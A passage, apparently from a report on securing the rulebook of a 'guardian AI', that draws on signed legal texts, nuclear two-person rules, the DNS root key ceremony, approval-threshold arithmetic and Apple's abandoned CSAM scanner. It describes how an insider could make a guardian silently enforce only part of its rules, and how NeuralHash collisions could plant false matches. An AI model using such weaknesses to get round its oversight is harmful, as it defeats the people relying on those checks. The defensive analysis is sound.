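A publisher keeps the laws in one or more Git repositories. A separate authentication repository holds signed statements that list the valid versions by hash. A new version takes effect only if enough keyholders sign the statement, ideally with keys on separate hardware devices. The reader's software starts from a version it already trusts and checks each later statement in order. If someone has altered, removed or reordered a version, the hashes or signatures won't match, and the software stops at the last valid one. A thief with only the password to the publisher's GitHub account could upload a false law, but readers' software would reject it.

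The signed statements can also include legal dates, so that a reader can look up what the law was on a given day, such as 1 January 2023. If the publisher later corrected the text, TAF keeps both the version that people could read at the time and the corrected one.

Vaderna and colleagues, who include TAF's developers, tried seven kinds of attack on it. The software detected five of them outright. In another, the attacker deleted recent versions consistently from all the repositories. People who already had a copy received an error, but new readers saw nothing wrong. The seventh attack succeeded completely because the attacker had stolen enough keys to meet every threshold.

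Copies in law libraries and archives help against such deletions, and each library can keep a signed log of the versions it has checked. If the libraries disagree, the software can't determine which is right. Vaderna and colleagues acknowledge that a government could force every publisher and library in the country to adopt a rewritten history. A copy abroad might then be the only true one, and the software couldn't help anyone persuade the public of that. New readers also have to confirm through another channel that they have found the real publisher's repository.

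TAF took only 20.8 seconds on a desktop computer to check the 3,346 signed versions of the city of San Mateo's laws. Fourteen American jurisdictions use it, including Washington, D.C., Baltimore and several tribal governments. According to NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, Maryland was the first state to adopt it, and did so for its regulations.

Many publishing staff were used to overwriting mistakes silently, but in TAF a correction appears as a new signed version and the mistake remains visible. Some hesitated to let outsiders read their repositories, because in their old systems anyone who could open the database could usually edit it. Several publishers reviewed decades of material before adopting TAF and found missing paragraphs and wrong numbering dating back to the 1970s. Without this review, they would have signed those errors as authentic.

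The District of Columbia also shows a better way to handle small corrections. A member of the public who knew the publishing system noticed a technical error in the District's legal code and proposed a fix on GitHub. The council's lawyer for the code accepted it with a click. The fix didn't need a vote, and none took place for Coconut Road either, but GitHub recorded who proposed the change, who accepted it and which words it affected.

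### Whether signatures would have exposed the three changes

None of these tools would have exposed any of the three alterations on its own. The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act covers official state publications, so it would not have applied to a federal bill or to Indonesia. Even a similar law in those places would have protected the text only after publication. The Government Publishing Office would have validly signed the texts containing the Coconut Road interchange and the 13-month figure, because both were in the enrolled bills it received. TAF, as its users run it now, would have preserved all three laws in their altered form from the day of publication.

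The earlier copies are more useful. The Government Publishing Office publishes bills at several stages, and signed copies of each stage give an investigator reliable texts to compare. The engrossed version of the Deficit Reduction Act would have shown 36, and the enrolled version 13. For the highway bill, the investigator would compare the text that both chambers approved with the enrolled bill, as the reporters did by hand.

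A stronger system would start at the vote, with each chamber recording and signing a hash of the text in front of its members. The presiding officers' software would not sign an enrolled bill with a different hash. The two chambers' hashes for the Deficit Reduction Act would have differed before the bill reached the president. For the highway bill, they would have matched each other but not the hash of the enrolled bill. TAF could hold these records if legislatures began using it before publication. Vaderna and colleagues are also testing TAF with in-toto, which would link the published law to the files from which staff produced it.

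Indonesia's law would have been harder to check in this way. The file grew from 812 pages to 1,187, so it would have failed the check even if every word were the same, and officials could have blamed the formatting, as they did. To avoid this, a legislature would have to compute the hash from the plain text of each article, without page layout, and then publish a list of the articles that differ. It would also need a settled text on the day of the vote.

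### The clauses that vanished from the Constitution

In August 2025, an error removed part of the US Constitution from the Constitution Annotated, a Library of Congress website that combines the text with legal commentary and had almost 15 million visitors in the 2025 fiscal year. The Library of Congress Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum* (2026) traces the failure to a routine update on 4 August, when an employee added notes on recent Supreme Court decisions to the clause about raising armies. One link lacked a required tag, which made the website's software stop processing Article I at that point. The rest of Section 8 and all of Sections 9 and 10 were missing from the page as a result.

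Section 9 protects habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review their detention. The subject was politically sensitive at the time, as Axios' *Library of Congress blames "coding error" for missing sections of online Constitution* (2025) noted in connection with the president's immigration policy. Members of the public reported the missing text to the Library on 5 August. 404 Media's *Constitution Sections on Due Process and Foreign Gifts Just Vanished* credits users of Lemmy, an online forum, with spotting it. Readers could compare the page with older copies in the Internet Archive and the complete text on the National Archives website. The omission did not change the law, as Putterman (2025) explained in *Yes, sections of the Constitution were missing on a government website*.

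Staff uploaded a corrected file that afternoon. The next day someone accidentally overwrote it with the faulty version twice in little over an hour, and the Library did not close the incident until 4:45 p.m. The Library of Congress Office of Inspector General found no sign of wrongdoing or outside influence, but it found that the system had no budget for improvements and that its test server crashed often and did not always show what the public would see.

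The missing sections were still in the file, and were lost when the website turned it into a page. A signature on the file would therefore have been valid, and its hash would have matched the approved version. A guardian AI could fail in the same way. If its software stopped reading at a badly formatted rule and used only the rules before it, the guardian would enforce only part of the rulebook, even though the signature was valid. An insider could cause this by leaving out a tag, and could plausibly call it a mistake. The guardian should therefore refuse to load a file that it can't read to the end, and report how many rules it has loaded so that the utility can compare the number with the approved text. An expert at the Government Publishing Office similarly advised the Library to use stricter automatic checks while staff are still editing the file.

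## Control shared among several people: nuclear weapons, the internet's root key, and tests of the second person

The second signature on the Deficit Reduction Act gave Congress very little protection. A second person is useful only if they can recognise a wrong act and stop it. The rules for American nuclear weapons set out both requirements in unusual detail, and much of the text is public.

### What the second person has to notice

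The US Air Force applies a "two-person concept" to nuclear weapons, the systems that carry them and certain critical components, and designates the spaces around them as no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of a team to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", so a guard who simply stands in the room does not count as the second person. Both members must also know the safety requirements of the task and be certified as personally reliable. Before starting this work, they must score at least 80% on a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, and they repeat the training every 15 months.

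If one member does something wrong, the other must stop it immediately and report it. The Air Force counts it as a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they didn't use it. The equivalent at the water utility would be to investigate any hour in which one engineer could have changed the chlorine rule alone, even without evidence of a change.

The Air Force also forbids certain pairings. Two people with only interim reliability certificates may not form a team, nor may a guard at the entrance and a worker inside. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people from any team that might get access to a weapon if they have access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets that includes ways of bypassing a weapon's safeguards. A utility that followed this example would not let the engineer who looks for weaknesses in the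 guardian AI also install its rules.

Seals on critical equipment show whether anyone has opened it. A two-person team must attach the seals, and the people who store and count unused ones are not allowed to install them. Someone who breaks a seal therefore can't simply take a new one to replace it.

The missile rules include a check that resembles comparing hashes. Before technicians mount a warhead, they load the operational code into the missile and obtain a verification number, which must match one that a computer at the base calculated separately. In a similar check of the guidance computer's memory, no one who has seen the expected number may enter the launch site until the missile's computer has produced its own number and staff have confirmed the match, presumably because someone who knew the expected number could make altered equipment display it.

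The U.S. Air Force now claims less for these controls than it once did. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) said their purpose was to "make sure" that a lone individual could not perform an unauthorised act. Since 2020, their stated purpose has been to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

### Two officers, and a veto from elsewhere

Crews of two officers control America's land-based nuclear missiles from underground launch centres. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) allow one officer to sleep on duty in quiet conditions, but both must be awake if, for example, the container holding the codes for checking orders is unlocked, the blast door is not secure, or the seals on a launch panel are in doubt. Both must authenticate an order before starting a launch. The encyclopedia article *Two-man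 rule* adds that the crew must turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both in time.

Two officers could still conspire, so the Air Force also relies on people outside the room. Normally at least two launch centres must be able to monitor each missile and cancel ("inhibit") a launch command. If only one centre sends the command, a timer delays the launch by at least 30 minutes so that the other centres can notice and cancel it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must begin the inhibit procedure at once.

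This arrangement eases the conflict between making rules hard to change and making them easy to repair. If an attack destroyed all the other centres, the last crew could still carry out a genuine order after the delay. The water utility could similarly let one plant manager change a rule alone, after a day in which any other manager could cancel the change. An attacker would have to deceive or cut off every other manager for the whole day. But the managers would have to watch for proposed changes, and a day may be too long to wait during an outbreak of disease.

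The Air Force may not relax or change the rules themselves unilaterally, and the Department of Defense makes one of its under secretaries responsible for approving each service's nuclear safety rules. Commanders may depart from many rules in an emergency and must then report it, but even in an emergency they may not use a weapon without an authenticated order. A war exercise is not an emergency that justifies suspending the two-person concept.

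### The president's sole authority

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no second person has to agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this policy to a 1948 National Security Council document. The president can ask for advice, but according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president proves their identity with personal codes, reportedly kept on a card called the "biscuit".

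The officers in the launch centre can therefore check whether an order is genuine, but the two-person rule gives them no say in whether it is wise. The Defense Department's definition of deliberate unauthorised use includes a nuclear detonation "not authorized by the President", so it excludes any that the president authorises. In the terms used for rulebooks, the two-person rule protects against tampering but not against corruption at the top.

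Members of the military must follow legal orders from a competent authority, so in principle they could refuse an illegal one. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

The main argument for sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to the coast in perhaps half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Critics accept that nobody could consult Congress in that time, but point out that the president alone can also decide to use nuclear weapons first, when there may be days to think. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict first use.

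Few changes to a guardian AI's rulebook could be as urgent as that. If an organisation lets its chief executive change the rules alone "for emergencies", it should have to show which emergency leaves no time for a second signature and limit the power to that case.

### Three officers and a published PIN

The key at the top of the internet's naming system is protected very differently, and mostly in public view. When someone visits a website, a server called a resolver looks up the site's numerical address. It starts from the root zone, a short list of the servers responsible for each ending, such as .org or .jp. Digital signatures let the resolver check that nobody has altered the answers. These signatures form a chain that begins with one secret key, the root key signing key.

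An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates this key under the name IANA. It keeps copies at two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign data without revealing it. About every three months, IANA holds a ceremony at one of the sites to use the key.

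IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a module. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone. Each officer carries a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, which contains a smartcard. Officers cannot reach their cards without IANA's staff, who control the building and the safes. The staff are not supposed to reach the cards without the officers.

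During a ceremony, staff open the safes and three officers unlock their boxes. The ceremony administrator inserts the smartcards into the module one at a time. Participants check that the hash of the file Verisign submitted for signing matches the hash Verisign's representative gives them. The module then signs the file. Enough officers must stay in the room while the module is active. Participants then seal the cards in numbered, tamper-evident bags and return them to the boxes.

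The smartcards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. A secret PIN would add some protection against a thief with stolen cards, but an officer could forget it and delay a ceremony. IANA relies instead on restricted physical access and witnesses. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the officers' duties include attesting to the wider internet community that the ceremony went properly.

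IANA streams the ceremonies on the internet and publishes the scripts, audit logs, photographs and independent auditors' reports on its web page *DNSSEC Information*. Anyone can compare the recording with the script step by step. Outsiders can therefore examine the ceremony much more easily than the handling of a nuclear weapon, where publishing every step would help an attacker.

A separate group of seven people can help recover the root key if equipment at the sites fails. IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key in its safes, and each of the seven holds one share of the key that decrypts them. Any five shares are enough to reconstruct the decryption key. Each shareholder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

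The best-known way to divide a secret like this, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

One person receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and another (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7 where x is zero. A person with only one point learns nothing, because a line through that point could have any value where x is zero. For a threshold of five, the dealer uses a curve with terms up to x⁴, which takes five points to determine. Real systems use arithmetic on a limited set of numbers, so that four shares reveal nothing.

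Even five corrupt shareholders could not sign anything without access to IANA's safes, because they would have only the key to the backups stored there.

### What the ceremony signs

The ceremony protects the root key, but nobody there checks whether the root zone is correct. IANA's policy allows the root key to sign only the set of keys used for the root zone, apart from signatures that prove IANA has the root key. Verisign uses its own key to sign the list of names. If someone altered the entry for .org before Verisign signed the list, resolvers would accept the false entry even if the next ceremony went perfectly.

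This division makes sense because Verisign has to sign the list far more often than every three months, and officers who arrive from several countries could hardly review every entry. But a utility that copied the ceremony for its guardian AI would still have to check each rule before anyone signed it.

### The lock, the pandemic and the new key

In February 2020 a safe at El Segundo failed to open shortly before a ceremony, delaying it by a few days. Two months later the pandemic prevented officers from travelling, so several of them sent their deposit-box keys to IANA's staff and watched by video. The staff produced signatures covering nine months instead of the usual three, so that no further ceremony would be needed that year.

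IANA had prepared by changing its policy. According to the policy's change log, a revision dated 7 April 2020 covered cases in which staff might generate extra signatures. A revision that November added rules for storing them and specified who must approve making them. Ordinarily, no signature may expire more than 180 days ahead. Extra signatures now need the consent of IANA's operator, Verisign's operator and the executives of both, and IANA's operator must withhold them until they come within the usual limit.

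The April ceremony worked, but it removed much of the separation between officers and staff. One organisation had the building, the safes, the officers' keys and a PIN that everyone knew. The main remaining protection was that the officers and the public could watch. Signing nine months ahead also created a risk, because the signatures would have continued to authenticate the Verisign keys they covered even if someone had stolen one.

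IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) now has separate procedures for the loss of the sites, the absence of officers and a high risk that either will last a long time. Any organisation that requires several approvers needs such plans before a crisis, because otherwise people will invent an exception under pressure.

Replacing the root key itself takes much longer. The new key, KSK-2024, first appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. It started signing 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. During that time, millions of computers had to add it to their lists of trusted keys.

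Many resolvers do this automatically. When they see a new key in a list signed by the old one, they wait 30 days before trusting it. If a thief steals the old key and uses it to introduce a false successor, the delay gives the real operator a month to notice and revoke the stolen key. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send in such data had recognised KSK-2024. It warned that resolvers that check signatures but lacked the new key would fail to look up any names. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, expected most people to notice nothing, except perhaps where AI-written code had set up its own configuration.

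On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change to the new key had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp names. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone in March.

A utility with 20 guardian AIs could replace their root key much faster than this. It would still have to install the new key at every plant before retiring the old one, because the guardian AI at any plant it missed would then reject every genuine rule.

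### What five signatures out of seven are worth

When five of seven approvers must agree, five corrupt approvers can force a change and three can block one. The chance of each depends on how often individual approvers fail and whether they fail together.

Suppose each approver is corrupt with probability 5%, and one being corrupt makes no difference to the others. There are 21 ways to choose five people from seven, and seven ways to choose six. The probability that at least five are corrupt is

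21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. One corrupt official acting alone would succeed with probability 5%, so the threshold reduces the risk more than 8,000-fold.

Now suppose that each approver is independently absent with probability 5%, because of illness or a lost key. Three absences prevent any change. The easiest way to find their probability is to subtract the chances of zero, one and two absences from 1:

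1 − (0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ + 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.0038

This is about 0.4%, or one attempt in 266.

With a threshold of three out of seven, the two probabilities swap. Three corrupt approvers are enough to force a change (probability 0.4%), while preventing one takes five absences (probability 6 in a million). IANA's two thresholds fit this pattern. It needs three officers several times a year, so a higher threshold would make absences a regular problem, and the staff and cameras give extra protection if three are corrupt. It should rarely need the shareholders, so it can set a higher threshold for them and accept the greater risk of delay.

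The 5% figure is only an illustration. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often a trusted keyholder is corrupt, and the result is very sensitive to that rate. At 10%, the chance of five corrupt approvers would be about 180 in a million, roughly 30 times higher.

### Approvers with the same employer

The assumption that the approvers are independent matters even more than the 5%. If all seven work for one company and will sign whatever its leaders tell them to, the utility effectively has only one approver. The table shows the result if a change still needs five of the seven approvers, but each employer has a 5% chance of turning corrupt and corrupting all its staff.

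| Employers of the seven approvers | Chance of forcing a bad change | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Seven employers, one approver each | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| Three employers, with 3, 2 and 2 approvers | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Two employers, with 4 and 3 approvers | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| One employer | 5% | 5% |

Moving from two employers to three doubles the chance of a forced change in this example. Two employers would both have to turn corrupt, but when there are three, the largest can reach five signatures with either of the others. The number of organisations on a list is therefore a poor guide to its strength, and a utility should work out which combinations could reach the threshold.

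Approvers with different employers can still be appointed by the same person. IANA's policy requires its officers and shareholders to come from separate organisations, but makes a security role within the operator responsible for "establishing and maintaining" both lists. A faction there could in principle fill vacancies with friends over several years, much as Jia Tan's helpers pressed for a new maintainer at XZ. An outsider might notice, because the officers' names are public, but the calculation of 6 in a million leaves out the risk of such appointments. If there is a 1% chance that one person can choose five of the seven approvers, the risk of a forced change is at least 1%. Raising the number of approvers to 70 would not reduce that risk if the same person could still choose enough of them.

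The two officers in a launch centre are not independent in this sense either, because they serve in the same force under the same commanders. That is tolerable for the two-person rule, whose stated purpose is to guard against a lone individual, but the arrangement is a poor model for an organisation worried about its own leaders. Approvers can also fail together if they share a nationality, software or a supplier of security keys, which is one reason some proposals would make rival states the approvers.

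### Whether a second person resists temptation

Companies often try to prevent bribery by requiring two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), the economist Schickora tested it with a standard corruption game, in which participants play officials who can accept a bribe and favour the person who paid it. There was more corruption when two officials decided together than when one decided alone. Schickora also studied the officials' chat messages to see how they reached their decisions.

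The psychologists Weisel and Shalvi found something similar with dice in *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015). One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then rolled privately and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player received that amount in euros, so two sixes earned them €6 each. The pairs reported a match about 82% of the time, compared with the 17% or so expected from honest players, although nobody could prove that any particular report was false.

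People who made both rolls alone also lied, but less, reporting a match in about 55% of rounds. When lies could benefit only the other player, pairs reported a match in about 42% of rounds. A reviewer with nothing to gain from a change may therefore still help a colleague who would benefit from it.

These results undermine the practice of multiplying the approvers' individual chances of corruption to judge how safe k-of-n approval is. If two approvers each have an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.25%. But if the second goes along with a corrupt colleague half the time, the chance is 2.5%, ten times higher. In the dice game, the first player could in effect invite the partner to cheat by reporting one six after another.

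The games differ greatly from a signing ceremony because the stakes were small, the cheating hurt nobody the players could see, and the dice players could not catch each other lying. A missile officer who sees a colleague break a rule has a duty to report it, and the colleague's career may end. The lesson about incentives transfers better. Weisel and Shalvi also found less brazen lying when the two players no longer gained equally from a match. A company that pays a bonus to both the programmer and the reviewer when a release goes out on time recreates the incentives of the original game. It could instead pay reviewers the same whether they approve or refuse.

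### Whether a second person notices mistakes

Hospitals have much more experience with honest second checkers. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of these linked double-checking with fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

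For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. For 3,296 of these, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the dose. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received a fully independent check. The nurses omitted or did not complete the other 231 checks.

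The researchers found no clear benefit where the hospital required double-checking. The odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without a complete one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data fit anything from a useful reduction to a modest increase. Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 0.71 times as high when they did (interval 0.54 to 0.95).

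The intervals for these two results overlap widely, so the real effect could be the same in both groups even though the results look contradictory. Nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful in general. The study provides very little evidence about independent checks because there were so few of them. But it shows that a hospital can require a second person, record good compliance, and still have almost nobody working out the answer separately. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

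A randomised experiment gives more reason for optimism. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check on the detection of medication errors*, put 43 pairs of nurses through a simulated emergency with two planted errors. Every pair that double-checked caught a wrong vial, compared with 54% under single checking. Double-checking caught a dose wrongly calculated from the patient's weight 33% of the time, compared with 9% for single checking. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A second check seems to have helped with both errors, but most pairs that double-checked still missed the wrong dose.

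The nurses were looking for accidental errors, but an insider will try to make a bad rule look normal. An expert reviewer with plenty of time might do better than a nurse in an emergency, but reviewers at xAI missed a plainly worded line about Musk. The utility could make the check of its chlorine rule more independent by giving the second programmer only the committee's sentence. That programmer would write their own translation before seeing the first programmer's, and a computer would test whether the two gave the same answers.

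Honest approvers can also overlook a harmful change, which makes it more likely to pass. Suppose all seven are honest, but each independently misses a well-hidden change two times out of three. The chance that at least five approve it is 57%. If one objection were enough to stop the change, it would pass only if all seven missed it, and the chance of that is about 6%. Letting any approver block changes permanently would give a corrupt one too much power. But the utility could let any of them pause a change for a few days and explain the objection to the others, who would then know where to look.

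The utility could also measure how much its approvers miss by occasionally planting a false rule among the drafts, as the researchers planted errors in the simulated emergency. A separate check would keep the false rule from reaching the pumps. If five of seven approvers signed it, the utility would learn that its threshold was much weaker than calculated.

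## Apple's list of forbidden images: checking rules that cannot be published

All the checks described so far require someone to read the rule. In August 2021 Apple announced an enforcement system whose rules hardly anyone could read. Before uploading photos to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, iPhones would compare them with a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The list could not be published because possessing such images is a crime in many countries, and because abusers who knew which images were on it could avoid them.

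Publishing only fingerprints of the images would not have been safe either. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) cites a demonstration that fingerprints made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA can be turned back into tiny grey pictures, some clear enough to identify a face. Apple's fingerprints were shorter and seemed much less vulnerable to this.

Apple could not inspect the images itself. According to its security review of the plan (Apple, 2021), the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold them. Apple would receive fingerprints from NCMEC and had to allow for the possibility that some came from other pictures, by mistake or because somebody had coerced NCMEC.

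### How the matching would have worked

An abuser could defeat an ordinary hash by altering one pixel, so Apple designed a perceptual hash, NeuralHash, which is meant to stay the same when someone resizes, crops or re-encodes a picture. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute the photo's NeuralHash and compare it with an encrypted copy of the list. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo.

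Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only after an account had passed a threshold of about 30 matches. Apple's employees would then look at the low-resolution copies and, if they saw child abuse, disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. According to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, the phone would receive no result either way, so its owner could not use it to find out whether Apple had flagged them.

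### What each safeguard was for

Apple first planned to take its list from NCMEC alone. After widespread criticism, it required suppliers in more than one country and published the threshold, as ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least two suppliers under separate governments | One government or corrupt employee adds a political image | Two governments cooperate |
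| One published hash of the whole list | Apple gives some users a different list | Everyone receives the same bad list |
| About 30 matches before Apple sees anything | Accidental matches | Someone sends a victim many specially made images |
| Human review | Bad entries and software errors | Someone coerces the reviewers too |

Under the supplier rule, Apple would keep an entry only if it appeared in lists from at least two countries. This is k-of-n approval applied to each entry, with k set to two.

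The encrypted list would be part of the signed operating system, which Apple distributes in the same form worldwide. For each version, Apple would publish one hash of the list, and users could compare it with the hash in their phone's settings. In a secure room at Apple, an outside auditor could also check that the list contained only entries the suppliers had in common. The auditor would not need to see any images, so the audit could show where the entries came from but not what they depicted.

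Apple chose the threshold by estimating how often NeuralHash would make mistakes. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, it wrongly matched three. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and wanted less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging any account. At the assumed rate, someone with five million photos would have five false matches on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be

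Σ (k ≥ 30) e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / k! ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

or about 3 in 100 trillion. Errors are not always independent, however. Somebody who takes 30 nearly identical pictures of the same scene could get 30 false matches from one coincidence.

The calculation also leaves out deliberate attacks. Within 48 hours of the publication of NeuralHash's code, anonymous programmers had made harmless images that matched chosen targets, and they released a tool for making more. An attacker could send a victim dozens of such images. Apple's answer was to run a second perceptual hash on its own servers before any employee saw the images. Eric Rescorla, then at Mozilla, pointed out on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that this second hash would have to stay secret, because otherwise an attacker might make images that matched both. If it leaked, Apple could replace it without updating anyone's phone.

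Apple's reviewers would judge only whether a picture showed child abuse, not whether it matched an entry on the list. They would therefore not report a photo of a protest unless somebody had also ordered them to. This is closer to an independent check than what most of the hospital nurses did, although the reviewers would know that the software had already found about 30 matches in the account.

### Pressure on Apple and its suppliers

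Abelson and 13 other security researchers argued that these safeguards depended on Apple's ability and willingness to keep them. Under government pressure, Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. A government could also pressure Apple to lower the threshold.

The supplier rule also does not prevent two governments from cooperating. Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus each submitted a list. Apple would have to accept any entries that appeared on both lists or change its definition of a separate jurisdiction. Counting suppliers, like counting approvers from different employers, is a poor test of whether they are independent.

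An attacker might be able to add a forbidden entry without corrupting the suppliers. Abelson and colleagues describe how someone could alter a real abuse image until its perceptual hash matched that of a different picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests. If the altered image reached two suppliers, both could correctly identify it as illegal and add its hash to their lists, without knowing that it also matched the protest photo. Apple's reviewers should reject the resulting matches, but by then they would have seen an innocent person's pictures.

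The researchers worried most that the scanner would be used for other purposes. Apple promised to scan only photos on their way to iCloud, but a software update could extend the scan to photos that never left the phone, or to text. Green Dam, a program that China required on all new PCs from 2009, was a precedent. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Rules about who supplies the list cannot stop whoever controls the software from using it for something else.

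Two of the critics, Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University, had built a similar system. They said that its possible uses by governments had "disturbed" them, according to MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple to Not Use the 'Dangerous' Technology* (2021). They noted that the Chinese messaging service WeChat already matched content to find dissident material.

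Apple replied that it would refuse any request to add other images. According to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021), Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that the child-safety organisations and an independent auditor could verify the list. Such an audit could expose an entry that Apple had added alone, but not one that two suppliers had agreed to add. A company may also break its promise to refuse if a law orders it to comply.

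In Apple's favour, its plan was more open than the scanning other companies already did on their own servers, where the public could see little of how anyone compiled the lists. Apple proposed to let users check that they all had the same list, and it published its design before launch. Abelson and colleagues praised that openness but thought the dangers of moving the scan onto people's own devices outweighed it.

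Apple delayed the launch, then abandoned the plan in 2022. The following August it said it could not have built the system without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users", a statement quoted in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024). Because the system never ran, nobody knows how well its safeguards would have withstood a determined government.

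Researchers were still finding weaknesses in 2026, when *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, a conference paper by Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, identified a leak that, as far as they knew, nobody had discussed publicly. If Apple stored photos with convergent encryption, which turns identical files into identical encrypted files, it might be able to identify people who had some listed images but fewer than the threshold. Presumably, once one account had passed the threshold, Apple could search other accounts for the same encrypted files. Even if correct, the cryptographic proofs that Apple published with its plan did not rule out this leak, because they did not cover how the rest of iCloud stored the photos.

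### Proofs about a secret list

Mayer and Kulshrestha later looked for ways to let the public check such a list without reading it. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) describes three kinds of proof.

The first lets a service prove that named outside groups have approved its list, so users would no longer have to rely on the company's word about who supplied or checked the entries. Child-safety organisations in several countries might sign, perhaps along with a civil liberties group.

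A second proof shows that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. A newspaper could ask for one for its photo of a protest. Suppose a signed list contains numbers in ascending order, with 210 directly before 340. Showing those two neighbours proves that 275 is missing, but it also reveals two secret entries. A zero-knowledge proof can show the newspaper that such neighbours exist without revealing what they are.

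Such a proof covers only pictures with that perceptual hash, so a photo of the same protest from another angle would need its own proof. The service would also have to refuse some requests about unlisted pictures. Otherwise, an abuser could submit pictures one at a time and treat each refusal as a sign that the picture was listed.

The third protocol guarantees that users eventually find out about false matches. This matters because people who never learn why they lost an account can hardly help expose a bad entry. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes how people on the chat service Discord turned automated scanning against others by promising them rewards for posting a particular image. Discord's software closed the accounts of those who posted it, without notice or explanation.

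Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems. But they acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully settle whether the public should trust the list or the software that uses it. An outside group's signature gives little assurance unless its experts have examined the images, and they would need legal protection to do so. The paper's accompanying code, CITP's *public-verification* (2021), had not changed since December 2022 when a software directory checked it in January 2025, which suggests that nobody was developing that copy into a product.

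Google researchers proposed a different compromise in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023). Their system blocks a harmful file or warns the user, but reports nobody. The organisations that supply entries sign them, and inclusion proofs like those used in transparency logs show that every device has the same list. If the system blocks a file, the file's owner can take the proof to a journalist or a judge and contest the entry publicly. An entry becomes public only if somebody who already has the file decides to reveal it.

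Thomas and colleagues tested two versions, one that runs in nearly real time and one that saves storage space. Both use ordinary hashes, so creating a false match is computationally impractical, but changing one pixel is enough to evade the block. They took no position on whether anyone should deploy the system, which cannot stop a supplier from signing a harmless item and only makes it more likely that the supplier will be caught.

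### Safety rules that would help an attacker

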